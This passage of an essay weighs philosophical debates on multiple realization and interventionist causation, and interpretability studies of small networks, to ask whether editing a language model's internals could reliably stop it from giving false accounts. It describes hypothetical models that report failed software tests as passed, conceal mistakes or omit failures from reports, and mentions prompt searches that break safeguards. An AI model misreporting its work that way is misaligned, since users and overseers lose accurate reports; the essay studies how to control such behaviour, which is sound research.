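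This creates a dilemma for anyone who claims that one functional kind has two realizers. If the realizers have the same causally relevant properties, they are not really different realizations. If they have different ones, they belong to different kinds, and few laws will hold of both. Shapiro called the generalizations that do hold across very different realizers "numbingly dull". For example, people can use any mousetrap to catch mice, but hardly anything else of interest is true of all mousetraps.

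Carl Gillett replied that Shapiro had assumed a "flat" view of realization, on which the realized property and its realizer belong to the same thing. On this view, some property of the whole corkscrew, such as its rigidity, realizes its ability to pull corks. Gillett argued that Fodor and others had been working with a "dimensioned" view, on which properties of the parts realize a property of the whole. The bonds between iron atoms in a steel corkscrew differ from the bonds between aluminum atoms in an aluminum one, so on the dimensioned view the two corkscrews do have different realizers.

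Engineers have reason to side with Gillett, because they change a model by changing its parts. Two mechanisms that work equally well may have to be disabled in different ways. A furnace at 1,000°C will melt the aluminum corkscrew but not the steel one. Similarly, two mechanisms in a language model might produce equally convincing false accounts but need different edits to disable them.

Kenneth Aizawa also answered Shapiro, arguing that several properties may jointly produce a result, so that a change in one makes up for a change in another. The resistance of a wire, for instance, rises with its length and falls with its cross-sectional area. Doubling both leaves the resistance unchanged, so realizers can differ in relevant ways and still belong to one kind.

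In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro accepted that genuine cases of multiple realization exist but set a strict test for them: the systems must be "differently the same". Two systems must perform the same function in different ways, and the differences must be relevant to how each performs it. The differences must also contribute to what the systems have in common, not just make one system better or worse at the job.

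Camera eyes, like those of humans, and the compound eyes of insects pass the test, but a well-known case involving ferrets does not. Researchers rerouted the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but they did worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart. Polger and Shapiro concluded that the brain's function had changed along with its wiring, so this was not the same function performed in a different way. After working through such cases, they judged that multiple realization is fairly uncommon in nature.

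Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that their test would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which a system keeps working even though its lower-level mechanisms have changed. Endicott complained that the book gave few if any examples of a mental state that is identical to a specific brain state. That omission would matter to an engineer, because a general argument that a mechanism must exist doesn't give enough information to edit it.

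Polger and Shapiro also held that producing the same behavior in the same circumstances is not enough to show that two systems share a psychological function. This is a reasonable standard for psychology, but it makes their findings less reassuring about control, because safety researchers often define a disposition by the behavior they want to prevent. If two mechanisms in a model both lead to false accounts that mislead users, engineers have to deal with both, whether or not the mechanisms count as two realizers of one function.

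### Altering one protein

The most direct evidence that a local mechanism can be enough comes from experiments on memory. Bickle argued in 2003 that brains differ greatly between species in their large systems, but much less in their molecules. His main example was memory consolidation, which turns fragile short-term memories into stable long-term ones. Work on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice points to the same signaling pathway inside neurons, a chain of molecules that includes a protein called CREB.

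The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments that altered a single protein in this pathway. The mutant animals could form short-term memories but could not consolidate them, while their senses, movement and motivation were unaffected. An engineer would like to remove one capacity from a language model with a similarly small edit and leave everything else intact.

Bickle expected more results of this kind because of how molecules evolve. The parts of a protein that matter most to its function change very slowly, and so do proteins that many types of cell need to stay alive. Any psychological process that affects behavior has to work through this shared machinery, so the machinery should be much the same in all animals that inherited it.

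Aizawa objected that the proteins in the pathway, and the genetic sequences that code for them, vary between species, so even memory consolidation has many realizers. But this variation need not matter for control. As long as disabling a protein blocks consolidation in each species, its exact sequence matters only for designing the alteration that disables it.

Bickle's reasoning is harder to extend to neural networks. Animals share the pathway because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Separately trained language models have no such ancestor, although they may share an architecture and much of their training data. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are a closer parallel. The mutation also works because the affected memories all depend on the same pathway. An edit to a model would be equally effective if every way of producing a false account depended on one component, but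 an example about animal memory can't show that deception depends on a single component.

Bickle and others also questioned the standard evidence that one brain can realize a function in several ways. People who recover speech or movement after brain damage usually perform worse than before. If the recovered ability differs from the original, the brain may not have found a second way to realize the same function. Recovery also tends to follow a regular course, through mechanisms that many species share.

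The regularity is encouraging for control, because an engineer who knows how a system compensates for damage may be able to block the compensation too. The loss of quality is less encouraging. A person who speaks haltingly after a stroke can still lie. If an edit makes a model's false accounts clumsier but users still believe them, the engineer has not solved the problem, even if a philosopher would say that the original function is gone. Some behaviors have to recover more fully than others before they are dangerous. Instructions for making a weapon may be useless if they are clumsy, whereas even a clumsy deception may hide a serious mistake.

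### What an implementation can teach

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) reject the assumption, common on both sides, that psychologists have no need to study the brain if mental states have many realizers. They distinguish two claims that often go together. Ontological autonomy means that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and must study the mind independently of whatever implements it. They think multiple realizability supports ontological but not methodological autonomy.

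They illustrate the difference with chess. People can play it with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so a pawn doesn't need any particular shape. Someone who already knows the rules has nothing to learn from the shapes, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from them. For example, the pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. Researchers who study minds are in this observer's position, since nobody has given them the rules.

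McGrath and Russin use this point against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks were at best implementations of symbolic systems and therefore had little to teach psychology. They also use it against Bechtel and Mundale, who inferred from neuroscience's usefulness to psychology that mental states can't have many realizers. Both arguments fail if studying one implementation can be informative however many others there are.

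Deep learning also challenges the grain objection. Bechtel and Mundale could say that humans and monkeys share a brain area because neuroscientists identify areas partly by function. To say that a human and a neural network share one, they would have to identify areas by function alone. McGrath and Russin call this a pyrrhic victory, because a "brain state" would then be the kind of abstract functional state that Putnam proposed.

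They add that psychological terms are usually vague enough that learning how they are implemented can correct them. The same is true of the term "deception" when it is applied to language models. Suppose an engineer traces two false accounts of a failed software test. In one case, the model's activations carry the information that the test failed, but later layers produce a report that it passed. In the other, the activations lack that information, and the model produces the most likely report. The outputs are identical, but only the first case involves information about the failure that the model could have reported. The engineer would have learned that the category "false accounts" covers two problems with different remedies.

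This is a good reason to study mechanisms even for someone who doubts that editing them will give general control, but it holds only if the mechanisms are intelligible. McGrath and Russin point out that an observer would learn much less from a game played with coconuts, whose sizes and shapes would be unlikely to match the roles of the pieces. Researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether its parts are more like carved pieces or coconuts.

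## The interventionist view: control without a single mechanism

Anti-reductionists and reductionists disagree about what a disposition is identical to. Interventionists think an engineer can leave that question open and ask which changes to a model would reliably change its behavior. Reductionists use interventions too, as Bickle did with the altered protein, but mainly as evidence that they have found the right mechanism. Interventionists aim to change the behavior reliably, whether through one mechanism or many.

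### Causes as handles

Under James Woodward's account of causation, which supplied the earlier test for a local cause, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, and the change in Y would come about through X rather than from some other source. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring one, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

The requirement rules out some edits that look successful. Suppose an engineer steers a model so strongly along a direction that it produces only gibberish. The model stops giving false accounts, but only because it can no longer give any account, true or false. The edit therefore gives no evidence that the direction can be used to control deception.

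On the interventionist account, X doesn't have to be small, physical or inside the system. Interest rates can be used to control inflation, and training examples can be used to control what a model does. An interventionist can therefore ask whether editing one direction or changing the training data prevents the false accounts under more conditions.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The same event can be described in more or less detail, so a single behavior usually has many candidate causes to intervene on. In 1992, Stephen Yablo proposed choosing among them by proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described with the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo held that the target's being red caused the peck and that its being scarlet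 did not, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Describing the target only as colored would be too broad, since she ignores green targets.

Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, made this more precise. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Redness screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target, but merely having a color does not screen off redness. Yablo used the idea to defend mental causes. If a person in pain would still have winced had a different brain state realized the pain, the pain is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is.

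Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected that this makes too many causal claims false. Suppose Y depends on X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. It would be odd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 just because X = 22 would have done so too. *Proportionality* (2021), a post about Woodward's book *Causation With a Human Face*, accepts the objection and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim can be false because it asserts a dependence that doesn't exist, as "some color" does, or true but incomplete because it omits one that does, as "scarlet" does.

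Laura Franklin-Hall raises a harder case, a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Setting it to scarlet makes Sophie peck and setting it to cyan doesn't, so it seems to give as much control as red versus non-red. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* replies that the claim about red is more informative, because it entails the claim about scarlet and isn't entailed by it. Engineers can easily end up with a scarlet/cyan variable. They often find a direction by contrasting two sets of prompts, and if all the deceptive examples are of one narrow sort, the direction may separate the two sets perfectly but give no information about other sorts of deception, the equivalent of crimson.

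### Causes that work whatever their realizer

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, used the same idea against an argument of Kim's. Kim held that if a brain state is enough to cause an action, the mental state it realizes can't also cause that action, because no further cause is needed.

The main example comes from experiments at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average rate, so one intention to reach can have many realizers.

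On List and Menzies's account, F causes G only if two conditions hold in relevantly similar situations: G is present when F is present, and G is absent when F is absent. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second condition, because a patient who took 200 mg would also recover. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first, because 100 mg isn't enough. Only taking at least 150 mg meets both. Similarly, the monkey's intention, rather than the particular firing sequence, makes the difference to its reaching, because without that sequence another would probably have realized the same intention and the monkey would still have reached.

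Kim answered that real causation is production, which is stronger than making a difference. List and Menzies replied that nobody had explained what production is, and that a cause can't produce an effect just by being enough for it. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is enough to ensure that he doesn't become pregnant, but it makes no difference to whether he does. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agreed that interventionism is the right way to answer Kim but thought that Woodward, List and Menzies were distracted by issues about multiple realization. Even if Kim can be answered without addressing those issues, an engineer can't avoid them, because whether an edit works may depend on how the model realizes the trait.

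List and Menzies call a causal relation realization-insensitive if the effect would still occur despite small changes in how the cause is realized, and realization-sensitive if it would not. If a monkey performed a specific movement only after one exact sequence of neural firing, the cause would be that sequence rather than the monkey's intention.

Whether realization-insensitivity helps or hinders an engineer depends on what the engineer can change. Suppose a model's false accounts depend on an internal goal of concealing mistakes, and any of several activation patterns can realize that goal. An engineer who could switch off the goal itself would stop the false accounts without knowing which pattern was active. If the engineer could only delete one of the patterns, the false accounts would continue, because another pattern would realize the goal instead.

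The definition also covers only small changes, in situations close to the actual one. Someone who fine-tunes a model or searches for prompts that break its safeguards may push it much further, to realizers far from any the engineer tested.

### Ambiguous manipulations

An engineer always sets a higher-level variable by changing something at a lower level, and which lower-level change they make can affect the result. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) illustrate this with cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their example, researchers find that total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it, without knowing that the total is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which helps prevent it.

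Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of LDL raises a risk score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A 10-unit increase in total cholesterol then raises the score by 20 if it is all LDL, lowers it by 10 if it is all HDL, and raises it by 5 if it is split equally. So raising total cholesterol by 10 units has no single effect on risk. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when specifying the value of the variable leaves the values of the underlying causes open.

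In their own version, one way of setting total cholesterol to "medium" gives a 0.1 probability of heart disease, and another gives 0.8. They warn that a randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If every patient took the same drug, and it happened to raise HDL and lower LDL, the measured probability would be 0.1. Nothing in the data would show that a different drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give 0.8.

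Retraining a model to stop giving false accounts could be ambiguous in the same way. The developer rewards honest reports, and the training algorithm determines which weights change. One training run might produce a model that admits when a software test has failed, while another might produce one that leaves failed tests out of its reports whenever it can. Both could score zero on a benchmark that counts false statements, but they would behave very differently when a user asked what went wrong.

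### The condition for control at the higher level

The cholesterol example can be turned into a general condition. Let L and H be the changes in LDL and HDL, and let T = L + H be the change in the total. Since L = T − H, the change in the risk score is

2L − H = 2(T − H) − H = 2T − 3H

H is still in the formula, so knowing T isn't enough to predict the change. Now let each unit of LDL change the score by a and each unit of HDL by b. Then

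aL + bH = aT + (b − a)H

and H drops out only if a = b. Total cholesterol gives control over the risk only if both kinds have the same effect per unit, in which case it doesn't matter which of them a diet changes.

The same reasoning works without the assumption that effects add up. Let x be the complete lower-level state of a system, such as all of a network's activations at one layer. Let V be a higher-level variable whose value x determines, and B a behavior. Write do(x) for an intervention that puts the system in state x. Someone who can choose only the value of V has no say over which of the matching states results. If two of those states led to different probabilities of B, the same setting of V would have different effects on different occasions. So control through V requires that

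P(B | do(x₁)) = P(B | do(x₂)) whenever V(x₁) = V(x₂)

Every way of setting the higher-level variable V to a given value must have the same effect on the behavior B. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate. V must also have at least two values that give different probabilities of B, or changing V would not affect B.

This condition is closely related to proportionality. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* defines a proportional cause as one at the highest level that still has determinate effects. We can find the proportional cause of Sophie's pecking by listing every hue from 0 to 360 degrees and grouping those that give the same probability of a peck, which leaves two groups, red and everything else. Splitting red into shades would add detail that makes no difference to whether she pecks, and merging the two groups would make the effect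 indeterminate.

The two-dimensional model from the first section shows why one edit failed where another would have worked. Ablation along r sets r·h to zero. The states (0, 4) and (0, 6) both meet that condition, but their drives are 3.2 and 4.8, and the model gives a false account whenever the drive is above 4. Setting r·h to zero is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, and its effect on the false accounts is indeterminate. Setting w·h to zero is also ambiguous, since infinitely many activations satisfy it, but its effect is determinate because the later layers respond only to w·h.

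In the cholesterol case, a and b could be equal only by coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a standard assumption in causal inference, which treats such exact coincidences as too unlikely to consider, would exclude determinate effects altogether, so they had to relax it. The drive w·h doesn't need a coincidence, because activations can affect the behavior only through it, so equal drives must have equal effects. This gives engineers a reason to look for bottlenecks that every route to the behavior must pass through, and not just for directions that correlate with the behavior.

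The condition is stricter in one way than safety requires. The probability of a false account can vary between realizers, as long as it stays below some acceptable limit. But that limit must hold for every realizer the model might use, including ones nobody has seen yet.

An intervention can also have a determinate effect on one outcome but not on another. Spirtes and Scheines describe a case in which every way of setting total cholesterol to medium gives the same risk of heart disease. The risk of a second disease depends only on HDL, so it still varies with the method. Likewise, an edit could reliably stop a model from giving false accounts but have unpredictable effects on its coding ability.

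### Testing the condition in a network

To test the condition on a real network, researchers need to define what counts as setting a higher-level variable inside it, and the theory of causal abstraction gives them a way to do so. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) traces the theory from general definitions, including those Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave in 2019, to its application to neural networks by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

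The theory compares a detailed causal model, here the network, with a simpler one, here an algorithm that the network may be carrying out. It uses two translations. One, τ, takes states of the network to states of the algorithm. The other, ω, takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. In the version given by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

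τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(algorithm under ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. So if two interventions on the network, i and j, translate to the same intervention on the algorithm, their results must also translate to the same answer. The two interventions then have the same effect as far as the algorithm is concerned, which is the condition for higher-level control.

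Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes four binary digits. The algorithm checks whether the first two digits match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same answer. Two of the network's hidden units carry the result of the first check. They are (0, 0) if the digits match, (1, 0) if the digits are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) if the digits are 0 and 1. "The first pair differs" thus has two realizers, which have the same effect on the output because the next layer uses only the sum of the two units.

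Researchers test such a claim with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. In the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. Researchers then run the network on an input that begins 1, 0, copy the activations of the two hidden units, and paste them into the first run. Under the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the output should change to 1, and it does. The output also changes to 1 if the copied activations come from an input that begins 0, 1.

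The score on this test is the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of such swaps after which the network produces the output the algorithm predicts. In large networks a variable seldom has its own neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which rotates the activation space until swaps within a small subspace produce the predicted outputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses both to study how one of Meta's Llama models reasons about cyclic concepts such as months.

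An interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces on actual inputs. This keeps the network in states it normally enters, whereas strong steering may push it outside them. But for the same reason, a perfect score provides no information about states the network might enter only after further training.

An interventionist doesn't need the algorithm to be the only correct description of the network. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This flexibility is useful because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, as Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

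### When the alignment map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction puts few limits on how complicated the translation from network to algorithm can be. Critics raised a similar problem for Putnam's early idea that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. They argued that, with enough freedom in choosing the map, almost anything would count as carrying out almost any computation.

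*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a comparable result for neural networks. Under four further assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. No layer may lose information about the input. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that would lead to it. The network must have enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

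The theorem is less surprising than it sounds. If an activation still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only outputs the result.

The experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, a model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text stops just before naming the person Kristi gives it to, and the model has to supply "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of research language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models they tested learned the task. Yet with a flexible nonlinear map, the interchange test gave perfect scores for models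 of every size when their weights were still random. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before. The largest began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but the most complex map gave it near-perfect scores at every stage.

These scores came from held-out examples, so the maps had not just memorized their training data. Maps that could only rotate the activation space gave more sensible results. They scored nearly perfectly only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

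The objection shows that a high score means little without some limit on the map, though it doesn't show that causal abstraction is useless. Any limit assumes something about how networks store information. An engineer who allows only linear maps may miss a mechanism that the model encodes nonlinearly, but allowing any map may lead them to "find" a mechanism in a network that has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks.

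An interventionist might reply that a swap which changes the output as predicted is a successful intervention, however complicated the map. That is true in a sense, but somebody who controls a random network this way has in effect built a second system to choose its outputs. They have learned nothing about which of the network's own states would lead to a behavior when that system isn't running. It is more useful to test whether the map predicts the effects of kinds of intervention that weren't used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers study these issues in connection with generalization and prediction.

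### One rhythm from many circuits

A small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters illustrates both what control at the higher level can achieve and where it can break down. The circuit drives the rhythmic movements of part of the stomach. Its neurons fire in a fixed, repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections between them. Very different combinations of settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

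This is multiple realizability in a system simple enough to simulate exhaustively, at least over a grid of settings. Inferring a mechanism from behavior is risky because two circuits with the same rhythm may produce it by mechanisms that have little in common. But whether those differences matter for control depends on how the circuits respond when disturbed.

Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues tested this on living tissue in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012). They removed the circuit from crabs and warmed it. Temperature is a demanding test because it affects every process in a neuron, some much more than others. Between 7 and 23°C, the relative timing of the neurons stayed remarkably constant from one animal to the next. Above 23°C, the timing varied much more between animals, and at extreme temperatures the circuits lost their rhythm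 but recovered it when cooled. The researchers concluded that high temperatures had revealed individual differences between the circuits that were hidden under normal conditions.

Within the normal temperature range, an experimenter could predict how warming would affect the neurons' timing without knowing how a particular crab's circuit was set up. Above that range, warming affected different circuits differently, so the condition for higher-level control failed. The experimenter could not have predicted from the circuits' behavior at 11°C which ones would hold up best at 30°C.

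An engineer therefore has to state the range of circumstances in which the condition holds. Two language models might give the same answers to every test question and respond alike to mild steering, then diverge under a stronger edit or after fine-tuning. An engineer who wants to rely on a method of control in those circumstances has to test it there, on models or prompts likely to differ in their mechanisms.

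## When do two mechanisms count as different?

The anti-reductionist case depends on how we count mechanisms. No two networks would ever share a mechanism if every physical difference counted, and no disposition could have more than one if only differences in behavior did. Shapiro's corkscrew example suggests ignoring differences that are irrelevant to the job, such as color. An engineer can make this more definite by treating two mechanisms as different, for the purposes of control, if some edit the engineer might make would stop the behavior when one of them produces it but not when the other does.

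Nobody understands deception in a large model well enough to apply this test to it. Researchers have worked out in great detail how some small networks do simple mathematics, but even there they have disagreed about how many mechanisms they had found.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. A network receives two whole numbers, a and b, both smaller than a modulus p, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. It computes a score, or logit, for every possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest score.

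Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer did this in 2023. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method the clock algorithm. It has three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates: cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, with a similar formula for the sine.
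3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The multiplication in step 2 is hard for most parts of a network, but attention can do it. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it couldn't multiply in this way, and found that it used a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm:

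1. Place each number on a circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is inside the circle, at cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle and compare the result with each candidate, which gives c the score |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c).

For 10 and 3, the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The hardest operation this requires is taking absolute values, which a network's ordinary units compute easily.

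The two scores differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks as the numbers move apart on the circle. The pizza algorithm fails when the numbers are exactly opposite, because pairs with different sums then share the same midpoint. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the center. The networks made up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another.

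This weakness makes it possible to tell the two methods apart by editing the networks. With p = 59, Zhong and colleagues deleted all but a few circles from each network. With three circles left, the pizza network still got 91.4% of sums right and the clock network got all of them right. With only one, the pizza network got 32.8% right and failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

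### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers argued that the contrast was overdrawn. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers meet each condition, but only 10 meets both. Similarly, a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a group of candidate answers that includes the correct one, and the groups for several frequencies together identify it. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

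The clock and the pizza have been described as "different realizations of one algorithmic template", like two programs that search a graph in the same order but store it differently, so that their compiled code may have little in common. This is Fodor's picture of one higher-level kind with several lower-level realizers. Knowing the shared template helps a researcher predict what the next network will look like, but an engineer who deletes circles will still get different results from the clock and pizza networks.

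Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that there were two realizers. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted each group's activations for every pair of inputs. The clock algorithm as described should put the points on a circle, but they filled a disc in both the "clock" and the "pizza" network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

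They did find another arrangement in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. There the activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with four coordinates: (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb). Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc. They therefore argue that all the networks learn either one universal shape or a simpler projection of it.

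Even if the networks share a mathematical structure, the same edits may not work on all of them. In a torus network, an engineer could erase *a* from one group of neurons by setting the first two coordinates to zero, without affecting *b*. This edit isn't possible in a disc network, because no direction within the group carries *a* alone. Zhong and colleagues also got different results when they deleted circles, and a shared shape in the first layer doesn't change those results.

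Networks can also use the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on modular addition with 256 neurons in the layer they studied. They measured the effective number of neurons as

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

where each a is the overall strength of one neuron's outgoing connections. Four neurons with strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2²/2 = 2. Under a standard training method, the effective number was about 154. When the researchers rescaled the learning signal so that every neuron received one of equal size, it rose to 254. Both networks placed numbers on circles and added them in the same way, and accuracy on new sums was 99.8% for the standard network and 97.6% for the other.

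Someone studying the algorithm can ignore how many neurons the computation is spread over, but it matters to someone deleting neurons. The computation spread over more neurons survived random deletions better, while the researchers could prune the concentrated one further.

Counting mechanisms by task can overcount them. Feucht and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August (reported in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, 2026). An engineer who disabled it to stop the model from adding months would probably damage its arithmetic too.

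### Six circuits for one task

In the next task, a network receives two rearrangements of five books on a shelf and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and together they form the group S₅.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve the task by multiplying matrices. Each rearrangement can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is as large as possible when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix.

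Apart from a trivial case, S₅ has six basic sets of matrices that work like this, with 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 dimensions. Each set gives a possible circuit, and a network can use several at once. The one-dimensional circuit records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, so it can't identify the answer on its own.

Chughtai and colleagues trained the same network 50 times, changing only the random seed. Most runs learned two circuits, typically the one-dimensional circuit and a particular four-dimensional one. Other runs learned different circuits or more of them, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The researchers concluded that the networks' circuits all come from one family, but that which members a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

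Researchers can tell these circuits apart by editing a network's activations. In one network, deleting the product of the four-dimensional matrices raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The same edit should have almost no effect on a network that had learned only five-dimensional circuits, because different sets of matrices occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space.

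Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and came to "completely different conclusions". They found neurons whose two inputs cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts a particular book in a particular position, so if such a neuron fires, the book is somewhere else. By ruling out positions for each book, the neurons together identify the rearrangement, and on this account the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

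Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure that both teams had missed. In the standard four-dimensional case, the matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors, shuffling them just as the rearrangement shuffles the books, so following the matrices and following the books describe much the same process. Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove lower limits on the networks' accuracy. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy three times faster than by checking every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

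So Chughtai's and Stander's teams disagreed mostly because each had described the same mechanism incompletely. But the runs do differ, because each of Wu and colleagues' circuits still belongs to one particular set of matrices.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count every valid explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

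The researchers first looked for circuits and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, with 159 different ways of mapping them onto the network. So the network did not have a unique circuit, a unique interpretation of each circuit, a unique algorithm or a unique location for a given algorithm.

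Larger networks had more circuit explanations. The median number was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks.

These totals combine several kinds of difference. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5. The neuron and its connections are the same in both cases, so these two readings can't be two realizers.

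The 85 circuits are real parts of the network, but their number doesn't show how hard it would be to disable them all. One circuit may just be another with a useless neuron added. Two circuits with no hidden neurons in common would be like Paterson's two poisons, since deleting one would leave the other working. If all 85 passed through one neuron, deleting that neuron would disable them all. An engineer therefore needs to know the smallest set of components whose removal would disable every circuit.

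Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness is unnecessary as long as an explanation supports prediction and control. They point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. They also warn against assuming that explanations become unique in larger networks. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

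### Testing for sameness without an explanation

Sun and Toneva looked for a way to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For each network, they alter parts outside its circuit to produce variants that do the task in the same way. They then check whether the other network's activations resemble the original's as closely as the variants' do. If this comparison can't tell the two networks apart, their equivalence score is close to 1.

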